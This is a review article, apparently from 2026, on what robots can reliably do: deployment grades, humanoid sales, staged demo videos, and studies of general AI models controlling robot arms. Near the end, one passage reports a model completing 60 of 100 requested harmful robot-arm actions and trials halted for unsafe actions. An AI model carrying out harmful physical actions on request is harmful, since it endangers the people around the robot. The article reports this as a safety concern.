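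Yann LeCun and Hurst also reject the optimistic argument. *Media Monitor* reports that LeCun thinks the methods that succeeded for language do not work for robotics, and that he said at Davos in January 2026 that no humanoid company knows how to make its robots smart enough to be useful. Hurst, whose company sells humanoid robots, calls the idea that more data is the answer fundamentally flawed. Commercial rivalry with humanoids might explain Brooks's doubts, because he runs a business that makes wheeled warehouse robots, but it can't explain Hurst's. In Quanta, Hurst and Kuindersma both say that clever ways of avoiding force control will not give robots all-purpose dexterity. Parada, whose team builds VLAs, agrees and thinks that even an internet-sized collection of position data would very likely need something more.

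The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because the optimists could collect force and touch data as well. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has built a glove-like device with a robot hand attached, which records touch at the robot's fingers while the wearer feels the forces on its joints. If devices like this become cheap and durable, the optimists could answer Brooks's objection by collecting better data. More recordings of the present kind will probably help robots learn more tasks that they can do by sight, such as folding and tidying, but are much less likely to teach them tasks that depend on touch, such as striking a match.

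## What robots do reliably at work and in the laboratory

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, examines what robots can do now on 14 concrete tasks. It covers how often robots succeed, how fast they work, what they cost, and how well they transfer, which means carrying a learned skill over to new objects, places or tasks.

They count a robot as autonomous if it perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and acts without human control. This leaves out most industrial robots, including the welding arm that repeats a programmed path, and any robot that a person steers remotely. For each task they judged whichever robot did best, whatever its shape, and chose one of five grades:

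- **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** robots have shown most of the skills in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or role.
- **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

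| Task | Grade, February 2026 | Reliability and speed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place warehouse goods | Production | Over 99%; close to human speed | Thousands of object types, in a fixed setting |
| Inspect things underwater | Production | Probably above 99%, judging from years of commercial use | Works in uncontrolled water |
| Carry a person through a large building | Pilot | No measured rate; similar robots move at 3–4 km/h | Mostly mapped buildings |
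| Deliver food | Pilot | Wheeled robots sometimes get stuck; about 7 km/h | Small zones in a few cities |
| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | About 95%; four times slower than a worker | Not shown |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items | 50 new items in a new home |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails on the first try; slow | New homes and new items |
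| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | 100% on rigid plugs in easy reach, at 27 seconds each | No robot has tried the full task |
| Insert small objects, such as keys | Significant limits | Often low or unclear; 3–5 times slower | Not shown |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Separate parts only | New homes, for some parts |
| Water plants | Significant limits | Spills, and pours on leaves | Not shown |
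| Take out the trash | Significant limits | Separate parts only; up to ten times slower | Very little evidence |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Single steps, such as grilling meat | Not shown |
| Assemble furniture | Early research | One type of plank; a person drives the screws | Not shown |

Three of the four tasks that robots already do outside the laboratory mainly involve travelling, and the fourth, warehouse picking, is a handling task. The table also makes any single robot look more capable than it is, because it collects the best results from many different robots. The arm that picks goods in a warehouse can't inspect a pipeline, and neither that arm nor a pipeline inspection robot can fold a shirt.

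Some grades may be out of date, because Physical Intelligence released π0.7 after the review and Google DeepMind released a new robot model in July. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, reports that this single DeepMind model controls a humanoid's entire body, so the robot can walk across a room and tidy up, but that its dexterity still lags.

### From warehouse shelves to kitchens

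Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that takes items out of storage pods and stows them in compartments. It adjusts its grip, so it can handle both a book and a bag of Skittles. It works at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't manage an item. Rivière and Denain put the reliability of such warehouse robots at over 99%, possibly 99.9%, but they base this on interviews with roboticists, not published records. An arm that moved 300 items an hour would fail three times an hour at 99% and about once every three hours at 99.9%.

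Vulcan shows transfer, since it handles a huge variety of objects. But it works in an area without people, and its hardware can barely move from side to side. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes from containers, is similarly limited because an employee has to bring it to the right spot. These limits are acceptable in a warehouse because the building stays the same while the goods change every day, so a company can arrange the work to require the robot to adapt in only one respect.

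DYNA Robotics has taken the same approach to laundry. Its robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels passed a quality check. About 2,000 failed, but a badly folded towel is easy to refold. In a separate test, DYNA's system folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with a success rate of 99.4%. The reported speed, about 60% of a person's, seems generous, because the robot took roughly 100 seconds per napkin and a person would have to take a full minute for that figure to be right.

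Towels and napkins are flat and uniform, so this record is weak evidence that robots can fold a household's clothes. Physical Intelligence has better evidence. One of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had never seen. Another, trained on data from around 104 homes, tidied new bedrooms nearly as well as a model trained in those rooms. So robots can already transfer some skills between homes. Mistakes in these tasks are easy to correct, though, since a robot that drops a sock can pick it up again.

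Physical Intelligence tested its robots on the Robot Olympics, a set of household challenges that included unlocking a door with a key and spreading peanut butter. The robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average. For most of the tasks, the company collected less than nine hours of new training data. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. The demonstration did not show that it could open others.

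In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the man who set the challenges says he had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence managed both with cameras alone. That is evidence against the strongest version of the argument that robots can't learn delicate work without touch. But a 52% success rate is far from reliable. Even if the robot could always try again and its failures were independent, it would fail twice in a row almost a quarter of the time.

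CATL, a Chinese battery maker, uses humanoid robots to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. If the claim is right, the robots are doing something difficult, because the cables twist and sag. They can be useful even if the skill doesn't transfer to other tasks, since the factory keeps making the same battery packs, whereas a household robot that could open only one door would be of little use.

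Robots have demonstrated much less in furniture assembly. The closest attempt that Rivière and Denain found was a robot at Berkeley that positions planks for an IKEA shelf. It handles one type of plank, and the last plank has handles added to make it easier to grip. A person drives all the screws. To pass the review's test, a robot would have to build a piece of furniture it had not trained on, at a quarter of human speed or faster.

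Cooking robots have more separate skills. Zippy's arms grill meat for professional chefs at roughly 60% of human speed, but in the demonstrations people had already peeled and cut the ingredients. Other robots have made an omelette or a peanut butter sandwich, but none had made a full pasta dish or a salad, apart from specialised appliances such as the Thermomix. The review's cooking task is also very demanding, because the robot must learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. No robot had attempted this, so the low grade partly reflects a lack of testing. Both tasks take many steps, so errors build up.

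### Driverless cars and other robots that travel

The most capable robots in public use are probably cars. In several American cities, passengers can ride in a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat. Rivière and Denain describe self-driving cars as widely deployed and call robotaxis the "poster child" of autonomous navigation, although they did not grade driving as one of their 14 tasks. Caterpillar and Komatsu have also supplied mining companies with thousands of driverless trucks, which haul material around the clock with little human oversight.

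Other travelling robots work in places where people can't easily go. Hydrus, a $45,000 underwater drone, films pipes and cables at depths up to 300 metres. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made 72 flights on Mars, where it had to fly itself because radio signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. Endurance is a common limit. Hydrus runs for two hours on a charge, about as long as the best four-legged robots. Wheeled robots can last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on rough ground.

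Rivière and Denain conclude that autonomy works where the environment is "controlled or forgiving". This fits warehouses and open water better than city streets, where nobody controls what a cyclist or a child will do and a mistake can kill someone. Driving is easier in other ways, because a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake, and it avoids the difficulties of physical contact. It is also a single activity with an enormous market, so companies could fund many years of development and use vast amounts of data.

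Driverless cars show that a robot can be highly capable and adapt well in public without being general. A robotaxi can handle roadworks, rain and unfamiliar drivers, but it can't carry a passenger's suitcase to the door. Operators also restrict the cars to certain areas and sometimes have people monitor them.

### What buyers do with humanoid robots

Sales of humanoid robots attract a lot of attention because one robot could in principle do many jobs. They are rising very fast, but nobody knows exactly how many robots have shipped. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two worldwide estimates, 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and over 22,000 from Counterpoint Research. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier. *China's humanoid robot shipments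 top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 from China alone.

Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a humanoid. The Chinese company Unitree said in August that it had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) notes that this total excludes wheeled and "humanoid-like" models, which other counts may include.

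The number of humanoid robots per year is rising, though the exact totals are less clear. *Media Monitor* counts roughly 15,000 for all of 2025. The 2026 total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to Counterpoint figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Almost all the robots come from China. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that two companies, AgiBot and Unitree, supplied about three-quarters of the market in the first half of the year. For comparison, Amazon has deployed over a million robotic units in its warehouses, most of them with little autonomy.

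Shipments measure how many robots people buy, not how much work the robots do. Counterpoint attributes most of the growth in the third quarter to theme parks, shops and public venues. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) shows an AgiBot robot doing one of these jobs, demonstrating a tea ceremony at a theme park in Zhuhai. A robot there can justify its price by drawing a crowd, even if it would be useless in a café.

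Factories and warehouses are buying humanoids as well. According to Briefly's *Humanoid robots step up their game*, UBTECH, another Chinese maker, says it sent more than 1,000 Walker S2 robots to factories in 2025. Liao describes robots on trial production lines, which suggests that many customers are still learning what the machines can do. *Media Monitor*, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that Agility's deployed robots do only simple tasks such as moving bins. Elon Musk said in January that only some of Tesla's Optimus robots were doing simple tasks in its factories.

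The Economist's *China is spending big on training* concludes that China will sell hundreds of thousands of costly and "mostly useless" machines in the hope of making cheap and useful ones later. The plan is plausible, because robots in use can produce the recordings that developers need for training, and mass production usually lowers costs. But it means that high sales today are better evidence of what investors and governments expect than of what the robots can do.

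Remote control makes it harder to judge what robots can do on their own. The 1X Neo, a $20,000 home robot, still needs a remote operator for most tasks, according to *Media Monitor*. Loki Robotics says its wheeled cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts for over six months, with people taking over remotely in many unusual situations. A firm can run a good service this way if one operator looks after many robots. If each robot needs its own operator, the robots do not replace any labour.

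Prices for humanoid robots vary widely. Rivière and Denain list $13,500 for Unitree's G1 and $130,000 for a humanoid from the American company Figure. AgiBot had revenue of about $300 million in the first half of 2026 and says it shipped 9,700 humanoids in that time, which implies an average price of about $31,000, or less if some of the revenue came from other products. No robot can yet do all of a cleaner's work, but a $20,000 home robot that could would pay for itself in about two years by replacing a weekly cleaner who charges $175 a visit.

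Robots can partly make up for being slow by working longer hours. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. A robot that takes three times as long but works 20 hours a day does almost seven hours of human work, close to a full shift. If it takes ten times as long, it does only two hours' worth. Running for 20 hours a day is hard for a humanoid that carries its own battery. Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, finds in Agility's first disclosures as a listed company that its newest robots charge faster and work longer between charges, but that their high cost is still an obstacle.

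### Has any humanoid reached human level?

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to robot makers, claimed in January 2026 that humanoid robots would match human ability within the year, according to *Media Monitor*. The year is almost over, and they have done so only in a few physical feats.

Running is the best example. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August, two robots ran the 100 metres in less than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds. The Economist reports that in the same month a Unitree robot called Superman reached 12.66 metres per second and then crashed into a wall. The robots at the games did much worse with their hands. *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match* (Gil, 2026) describes trouble picking up beans with tweezers and opening a jar.

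Evidence from outside the games supports the same conclusion. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* lists untangling cables and chopping vegetables among the simple tasks that robots still struggle with. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes that failure rate from Stanford's AI Index. Such an average depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose, and robots do far better on T-shirts. But an ordinary person can do nearly all common household tasks, so a machine at human level would need to score highly on any reasonable selection of them. Huang's prediction was wrong as a statement about general ability.

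### What a demonstration video can prove

Videos are probably a large part of why many people have a higher opinion of robots than this evidence supports. Newman points out that a company may film a hundred attempts and publish the one that worked. If a robot succeeds at a task only 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-0.05)^n$. For 50 attempts, which can be filmed in an afternoon, that chance is 92%.

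A company can also arrange the scene to avoid tasks the robot can't do, or edit out its mistakes. Rivière and Denain found videos of robots tidying that ran at up to ten times normal speed. Black says that in staged videos, a person is usually operating the robot with a remote control, or else the robot is following a program that is useless for anything else.

A live show can't be edited, but the robots may still be following a script or a remote operator. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* describes an October 2024 event where Optimus robots served drinks. Musk told the audience that Optimus was "not a canned video", which was true but left open who or what was controlling the robots. The same article describes Unitree's martial arts performance at China's Spring Festival Gala in February 2026, in which robots and people moved in perfect synchrony. The robots' balance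 was real and impressive, but a dance is planned in advance, so it is a poor test of whether a robot can decide what to do.

An honest video proves that a robot can do something at least once, and longer videos prove more. Figure released an uncut, hour-long video of a humanoid robot sorting packages, in which viewers can see it struggle and recover. Public competitions are also harder to manipulate, because spectators see the failures. Physical Intelligence set a good example by publishing π0.7's unfinished attempt with an air fryer and explaining that a person had coached the robot through the steps.

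A fair test would define success beforehand and report every attempt, including failures and any help from a person. It would also report how long each attempt took in real time and which objects and rooms were new to the robot, since a robot may have practised for months with the same objects used in the test. Even a robot that never fails needs about 300 successes in a row before a tester can be 95% confident that it works at least 99% of the time.

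Tests on this scale exist but are expensive. The Toyota Research Institute used 1,800 real-world runs and 47,000 simulated ones to compare a broadly trained, then fine-tuned model with single-task networks. The broadly trained model did at least as well on nearly all the tasks. Most of the cost of real-world runs comes from the robots and the people who put everything back in place after each attempt.

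RoboArena spreads the work of evaluation among volunteers, who compare policies in pairs. The results are used to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* favours this approach because it needs fewer expensive trials and makes it harder for developers to tailor a policy to a fixed test. However, It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some volunteer teams often did not complete all their assigned evaluations. Elo ratings are also only relative, so the top policy could still fail most of the time.

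Records from paying customers avoid this problem if readers know who compiled them. Techstrong's *Bodies Brains LINKED* (2026), a review of humanoids at companies such as BMW and the logistics firm GXO, labels each figure as independent, customer-reported or vendor-reported. Much of the evidence for the most impressive results above, including CATL's 99%, comes from companies with a stake in the outcome. Agility's stock market listing should help a little. Black expects its quarterly reports to cover how its robots compare with human workers and any safety or mechanical problems, which a promotional video would leave out.

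## How robots perform on tasks they were not trained for

The most direct test of whether a robot is narrow is to give it a task it was not trained for. Two studies from November 2026 did this with real robots, with seemingly contradictory results. In one, no system succeeded at more than 13% of unfamiliar tasks of any type. In the other, a general-purpose AI model with no training on the tasks controlled a robot arm and succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts.

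### What training on a task achieves

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, tested eight AI systems on four robots over 41 days in September and October 2026. The robots were the SO-101, a low-cost arm; the Franka, a research-grade arm; a pair of YAM arms; and Unitree's G1 humanoid. Five of the systems were vision-language-action models (VLAs). The other three were the general-purpose models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

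One part of the study measured how well the VLAs perform tasks they have been trained on. The researchers chose five tasks for each robot, such as closing a laptop or sweeping tissues into a dustpan. Operators recorded 100 demonstrations of each task, on the same robot and in the same place as the test. Each VLA trained on these recordings and then made 25 attempts per task. The table gives the average success rates.

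| VLA | SO-101 | Franka | Two YAM arms | G1 humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% |

After a hundred demonstrations, π0.5, an earlier model from the makers of π0.7, was fairly reliable on all three sets of arms. The other VLAs' results varied much more across tasks and robots. On the Franka, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never got a marker into a pen holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but succeeded with the marker 88% of the time. GR00T N1.7 came first on the SO-101 and last on the YAM arms. Each robot was tested on different tasks, so the change of robot may not explain the difference in ranking.

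The humanoid failed all 625 attempts at five household tasks in real homes in Malaysia: putting a plate in a rack, carrying a box to a table, folding a towel, loading a washing machine and hanging up some keys. Each task takes several steps. To move the box, for example, the robot has to walk forward, squat, pick the box up, stand, turn, walk again and set it down. Fewer than 40% of attempts met even a quarter of the criteria for a task.

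The VLAs had trained on exactly these tasks, so their failure is not an example of narrowness. The hardware is not the main obstacle either, since people wearing virtual-reality headsets had steered the same model of robot through each task 100 times. The trained policies could not reproduce what the operators had done.

### What happens without it

The other part of *RoboColosseum* tested systems on tasks they had not been trained for. Operators at 124 sites, including offices, homes, parks, food courts and factories, made up tasks using the objects around them. Two systems then tried each task in turn, from the same starting arrangement. Without knowing which systems they were watching, the operators recorded which did better and how far each got, and rated the task's difficulty from 1 to 10. The study included 5,699 comparisons, each on a different task. The VLAs had general training on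 the robot being used, and the three general models were used as released.

Since the systems faced different tasks, some could have had an easier draw. To rank them fairly, Nguyen and colleagues used a Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that separates a pupil's ability from a question's difficulty:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's ability and $\beta$ is the task's difficulty. A system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that falls short by two units succeeds about 12% of the time. The estimate of a task's difficulty goes up if both systems fail and down if both succeed. The operator's rating provides a starting estimate.

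The raw success rates were very low. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories, such as stacking, opening and closing, and handling cloth, and no system had a success rate above 13% in any category. Across all systems, the success rate fell from 30.7% on tasks rated 1 to 4 for difficulty to 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10. The average progress score fell from 56.6% to 3.5%, so the robots usually failed near the start of the hardest tasks.

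In 901 of the comparisons, a general model competed against a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which is built for robot control. The general model got further in 394, the VLA got further in 265, and the rest were ties. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which nobody had adapted to these robots, made more progress than their VLA opponents, by an average of 12.1 and 11.0 percentage points respectively. Grok 4.7 trailed its VLA opponents by an average of 7.5 points.

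The drop from 84% or 93.6% to 13% or less overstates the effect of task training. The trained tasks were few and fixed, with demonstrations from the test site, while the untrained tasks varied in place and difficulty. The two parts of the study also started from different versions of the VLAs.

A simulated test gives a cleaner comparison because it changes one thing at a time. *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems on LIBERO-PRO, a set of tabletop tasks. One is π0.5, which had trained on the original versions of the tasks. The other is the paper's own system, in which a general model moves the arm without any training on the tasks.

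| What changed | π0.5, trained on the original tasks | MotorMind, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.3% | 66.7% |
| The wording of the instruction | 98.3% | 58.3% |
| The objects | 95.0% | 46.7% |
| The positions of the objects | 36.7% | 51.7% |
| The task | 23.3% | 58.3% |

The trained policy handled new wording and new objects, but it lost most of its skill when the objects moved or the task changed. MotorMind did worse on the familiar tasks, but its performance varied much less across the changes. A version of π0.5 with no LIBERO training failed every attempt.

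Earlier benchmarks show that trained robot policies are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions than to lighting or background, according to a summary in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026). Liao, Cui and colleagues also note that published tests typically use fewer than 15 attempts per task, which makes such weaknesses easy to miss.

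### A general model at the controls

MotorMind is an agentic manipulation policy, meaning that a general-purpose AI model commands a robot arm directly and revises its actions as it goes. In earlier systems, a language model usually chose from ready-made skills, which limited what the robot could do, or wrote a whole control program in advance, which it could not revise once the robot had started.

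The strongest results for this approach come from Apple. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) introduces AMP1, a harness that lets a model control a robot by writing short Python programs. The harness supplies camera images, distance measurements and a three-dimensional map of the objects it detects. It contains no routines for grasping, pushing or placing, so the model must work out those movements itself.

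One simulated episode shows how the loop works. Claude Opus 5.5 had to put a banana in a bowl, and it took eight turns:

1. The model reads the instruction and looks at two camera views, one of which has labels on the detected objects.
2. It retrieves the measured points on the banana's surface and fits a box around them to find the banana's size and direction.
3. It chooses where to grip. The average of the points could lie in the empty space inside the banana's curve, so the model picks the measured point nearest to that average. It previews the movement, and a collision check warns that the gripper would touch the table.
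4. It raises the grip slightly and moves the arm into position.
5. The wrist camera shows the banana between the open fingers, so the model closes them and lifts.
6. The gripper's reading has risen from 0.28 to 0.55, which the model takes as a sign that the banana slipped or turned. It also measures the bowl's position again.
7. It estimates that the banana now hangs about 7 cm below the gripper, carries it high enough to clear the rim and lowers it.
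8. It opens the gripper, and the simulator registers that the banana is in the bowl.

For each movement, the model writes a list of waypoints. A waypoint gives the gripper's position and angle, the time it should arrive and whether it should be open or closed. The harness fills in the path between them. If the gripper has to go from position $p_0$ to $p_1$, then after a fraction $u$ of the available time it should be at

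$$p(u)=p_0+(10u^3-15u^4+6u^5)(p_1-p_0)$$

The polynomial rises from 0 to 1 and makes the arm start and stop smoothly. The harness then calculates the joint angles for every moment of the path. If the arm can't reach a point or would have to move too fast, the harness rejects the whole movement and sends the model the reason. Bagherieh and colleagues found that the model repaired a rejected plan in 40% of its simulated episodes.

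### How well it works

AMP1 succeeded in 85.6% of attempts on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks, when it used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The best VLA on the public leaderboard scored 49.2%. FLUX 3 Action, the best world-action model (a type that predicts video as well as movement), scored 42.9%. With vaguer instructions, such as ones that did not name the object, FLUX 3 Action's score fell to 28.4% and AMP1's to 84.0%.

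Bagherieh and colleagues attribute 121 of AMP1's 173 failures to the benchmark. In 44 of these, they judge that the robot did what the instruction asked but the automatic scorer rejected it. Counting those as successes would raise the score to 89.3%. In the other 77, the object was too wide, heavy or awkward for a normal grip. Those failures are harder to blame on the benchmark, because AMP1 sometimes found another way, such as putting one finger through the hole of a bagel.

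Apple's researchers designed 12 tasks for the real-world test. Each system attempted every task nine times, on three copies of a Franka set-up. AMP1 used Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows six of the tasks and the overall result.

| Task | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | AMP1 | AMP1's average time to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube and a banana in a bowl | 9 | 9 | 9 | 182 s |
| Pack canned food into a bin | 2 | 7 | 9 | 208 s |
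| Put every tool except the hammer in a bin | 3 | 2 | 9 | 403 s |
| Pour blue cubes onto a plate | 1 | 5 | 7 | 235 s |
| Put an upside-down bowl on a plate | 2 | 0 | 7 | 484 s |
| Cover each cube with a cup, then uncover the yellow one | 0 | 0 | 9 | 226 s |
| All 12 tasks (out of 108) | 30 | 49 | 104 | 280 s |

All three systems succeeded every time with the cube and banana. The specialist policies did badly when they had to work out which objects to move or what to do first, and they sometimes picked up the hammer they were supposed to leave alone. AMP1 also used methods that nobody had programmed. In one episode, the upside-down bowl was too wide to grip, so the robot slid the plate against the bin the bowl was resting on, then pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate.

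The comparison favours AMP1 in one respect, because AMP1 could reset the arm and carry on after a collision stopped it, while the same error ended a specialist policy's attempt. Without resets, AMP1 succeeded in 94 of 108 attempts. Apple's headline claim is that AMP1 cut failures by factors of 15 and 20. Without resets, those factors fall to about four and six, which is still a large improvement.

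AMP1's main drawback is its speed. Its successful attempts averaged 280 seconds, and the arm was moving for only 69 of those seconds. Reasoning and processing took the other 211. The specialist policies averaged about a minute or less on the tasks they completed. Apple limited each attempt to five minutes but did not count reasoning time, and the simulators pause during that time. AMP1 also can't change a movement once it has started, so it could not reliably catch an object that starts to roll.

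The delay is worse for humanoids because they need constant control. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robot maker Galbot had the model direct a simulated humanoid through 30 seconds of movement. This took 250 calls at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours, with the simulation frozen during every call.

MotorMind reduces the problem by using a smaller, faster model and running a monitor in parallel. While the arm carries out a short batch of moves, such as "forward 12 mm", the monitor checks new images and can cancel the remaining moves. In simulation, MotorMind succeeded in 80% of tests with objects on a moving conveyor. On a real arm, it placed a cube, a toy corn cob or a battery in the right container 95% of the time, even though a person moved things around in half of the tests. These placements are much simpler than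 most of Apple's tasks.

### Where the skill comes from

The choice of general model greatly affects performance. Bagherieh and colleagues ran 13 models in the same harness, and their scores on RoboLab-120 ranged from 12.8% to 85.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.8%, the smaller Haiku 5.5 scored 51.6%, and the older Opus 4.5 scored 35.2%. Li and colleagues raised MotorMind's success rate from 66.7% to 83.3% by giving it a stronger model, GPT-6 Sol. Robots of this kind can therefore improve as general AI improves, without anyone recording more demonstrations.

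Stronger models also benefit less from ready-made routines. When Apple added routines for grasping and placing, the six weakest models did better, but the four strongest did worse, by up to 7.5 percentage points. Bagherieh and colleagues think the routines hid mistakes that a strong model would have detected and corrected. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

With ordinary colour images and no distance measurements or camera settings, Opus 5.5 still scored 75.8%, while Haiku 5.5 fell to 10.7%. In one such episode, Opus 5.5 calculated where its wrist camera was mounted by moving the gripper to several known positions and matching features between the images. Trained policies, by contrast, tend to depend on a familiar camera position.

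AMP1 can also learn from practice. On RoboDojo, a harder benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for two arms, it first scored 26.4% with Opus 5.5. The researchers then gave the model a folder for notes and code that it could keep between attempts. After up to 48 practice attempts per task, it scored 84.1% on arrangements it had not practised, compared with 68.9% for the best system on the leaderboard. They repeated the practice five times for each task and kept the best run, so a single run would probably score lower.

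In one of these tasks, taken from mahjong, the robot had to pick up a tile and stand it in a row, but it was not told that the tile also had to be the right way up. The model inferred this rule by comparing pictures of a failed attempt and a successful one, and it recorded which end of the tile was the top. Its success rate on new arrangements of the task rose from 10% to 100%.

The knowledge also transferred between tasks. In another experiment, the model tried each of the 42 tasks once, in random order, and was told only whether it had succeeded. Its overall success rate rose to 57.6%. After the first ten tasks, its success rate on the last twelve, which it had not yet seen, had risen from 24% to 47%. Its notes covered things that every task needs, such as the robot's coordinates and how to judge distance without a depth sensor. The model's parameters never changed, and no engineer adapted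 the system to individual tasks.

### Why the two studies look so different

Control software is probably the largest reason for the gap between *RoboColosseum* and Apple's results. With Opus 5.5 on the same 30 RoboLab tasks, AMP1 scored 84.7% and Astranomy, another harness, scored 25.3%. The two harnesses differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't show which feature helped. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of GPT-6 as a robot controller, cites work on Claude models that also found that the way a model connects to the robot strongly affects performance.

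*RoboColosseum* gave its general models much less freedom in controlling the robot than AMP1 had. They had to specify a target angle for every joint, one move at a time, with medium reasoning effort and at most 30 calls to the model. AMP1 could describe where the gripper should go, use code and distance measurements, and reason at high effort. It averaged 34.8 calls per episode in simulation, which is over *RoboColosseum*'s limit. Nobody has run AMP1 on *RoboColosseum*'s tasks, so how much the restrictions affected the results there is conjecture.

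The choice of tasks matters too. With plain colour images, AMP1 combined with Opus 5.5 scored 75.8% on RoboLab-120 but 26.4% on RoboDojo before practice, though RoboDojo also differs in using two arms. *RoboColosseum*'s operators invented thousands of tasks, including many they rated very hard, while Apple's researchers chose twelve.

Easier tasks can't be the whole explanation, because they should have helped the VLAs as well. In the Rasch model, making every task easier by the same amount multiplies every system's odds of success by the same factor, so the ratio between systems stays the same. General models were only modestly ahead of VLAs in *RoboColosseum*, but in Apple's test AMP1's odds of success were about 17 times those of π0.5, even without error recovery. Apple's tasks may have suited general models especially well, since many involve categories, order or memory, but nobody has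 tested how much this contributed.

The effects of the setting and the robot's body are also uncertain. Apple used three similar workstations, whereas *RoboColosseum* tested robots in parks and food courts. Unfamiliar surroundings would probably make tasks harder, but neither study isolated that effect for general models. Both used the Franka arm, so different bodies can explain only part of the gap. The humanoid results don't conflict with Apple's, because only VLAs attempted the humanoid tasks.

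Apple did measure the effect of scoring, which was smaller. Of AMP1's 104 successes, 10 came from error recovery. *RoboColosseum* scored attempts more strictly, since an operator could stop a dangerous attempt and count it as a failure.

Other evaluations of GPT-6 Astra disagree in similar ways. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that it led the public policies on RoboDojo with 22.48%, but did worse than the best of them on memory, precision and long tasks. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that the same model scored 92.1% on a benchmark made to test memory, against 60.8% for the best trained policy on the leaderboard. People scored 90.5%, though with different controls. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) warns that tests on particular benchmarks show only part of what the model can do.

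A system that will attempt almost any task also brings new risks. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes trials on real robots that researchers had to stop because of unsafe actions. It also cites a test in which people asked GPT-6 Astra to perform deliberately harmful actions with a robot arm. The model completed 60 of 100 trials and refused only two.

### Combining known skills

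Trained policies are also becoming less narrow. Language models can handle new requests by combining things they have learned. Ai and colleagues say earlier VLAs could not do this and often struggled even with instructions from their training. They report that π0.7 can follow varied instructions in kitchens that were not in its training data.

A person can coach π0.7 through an unfamiliar job in words, one step at a time. The developers then train its planning network on the record of that coaching, so that the network can supply the steps next time and the robot can work alone. This is much easier than steering the arms through hundreds of demonstrations. But the plan still comes from the coach, so success shows that the robot can combine known movements in a new order, not that it can work out an unfamiliar task by itself.

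In *Zero-WAM*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to watch a video of a person doing a task and then do the task with a robot's arms. It succeeded in 47.0% of attempts at seven simulated tasks excluded from its training, 29.5 percentage points more than the best comparable model. It had trained on 43 other tasks in the same simulator, so the surroundings were familiar.

Trained policies and general models can also work together. Galbot used GPT-6 Astra to choose the target and position the gripper, then π0.5 to carry out the movement. This combination succeeded in 48% of attempts on part of RoboDojo. When Astra controlled a robotic hand directly, it struggled to coordinate the fingers. Specialist training is likely to remain useful longest for quick movements with a lot of contact.

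### What "narrow" now describes

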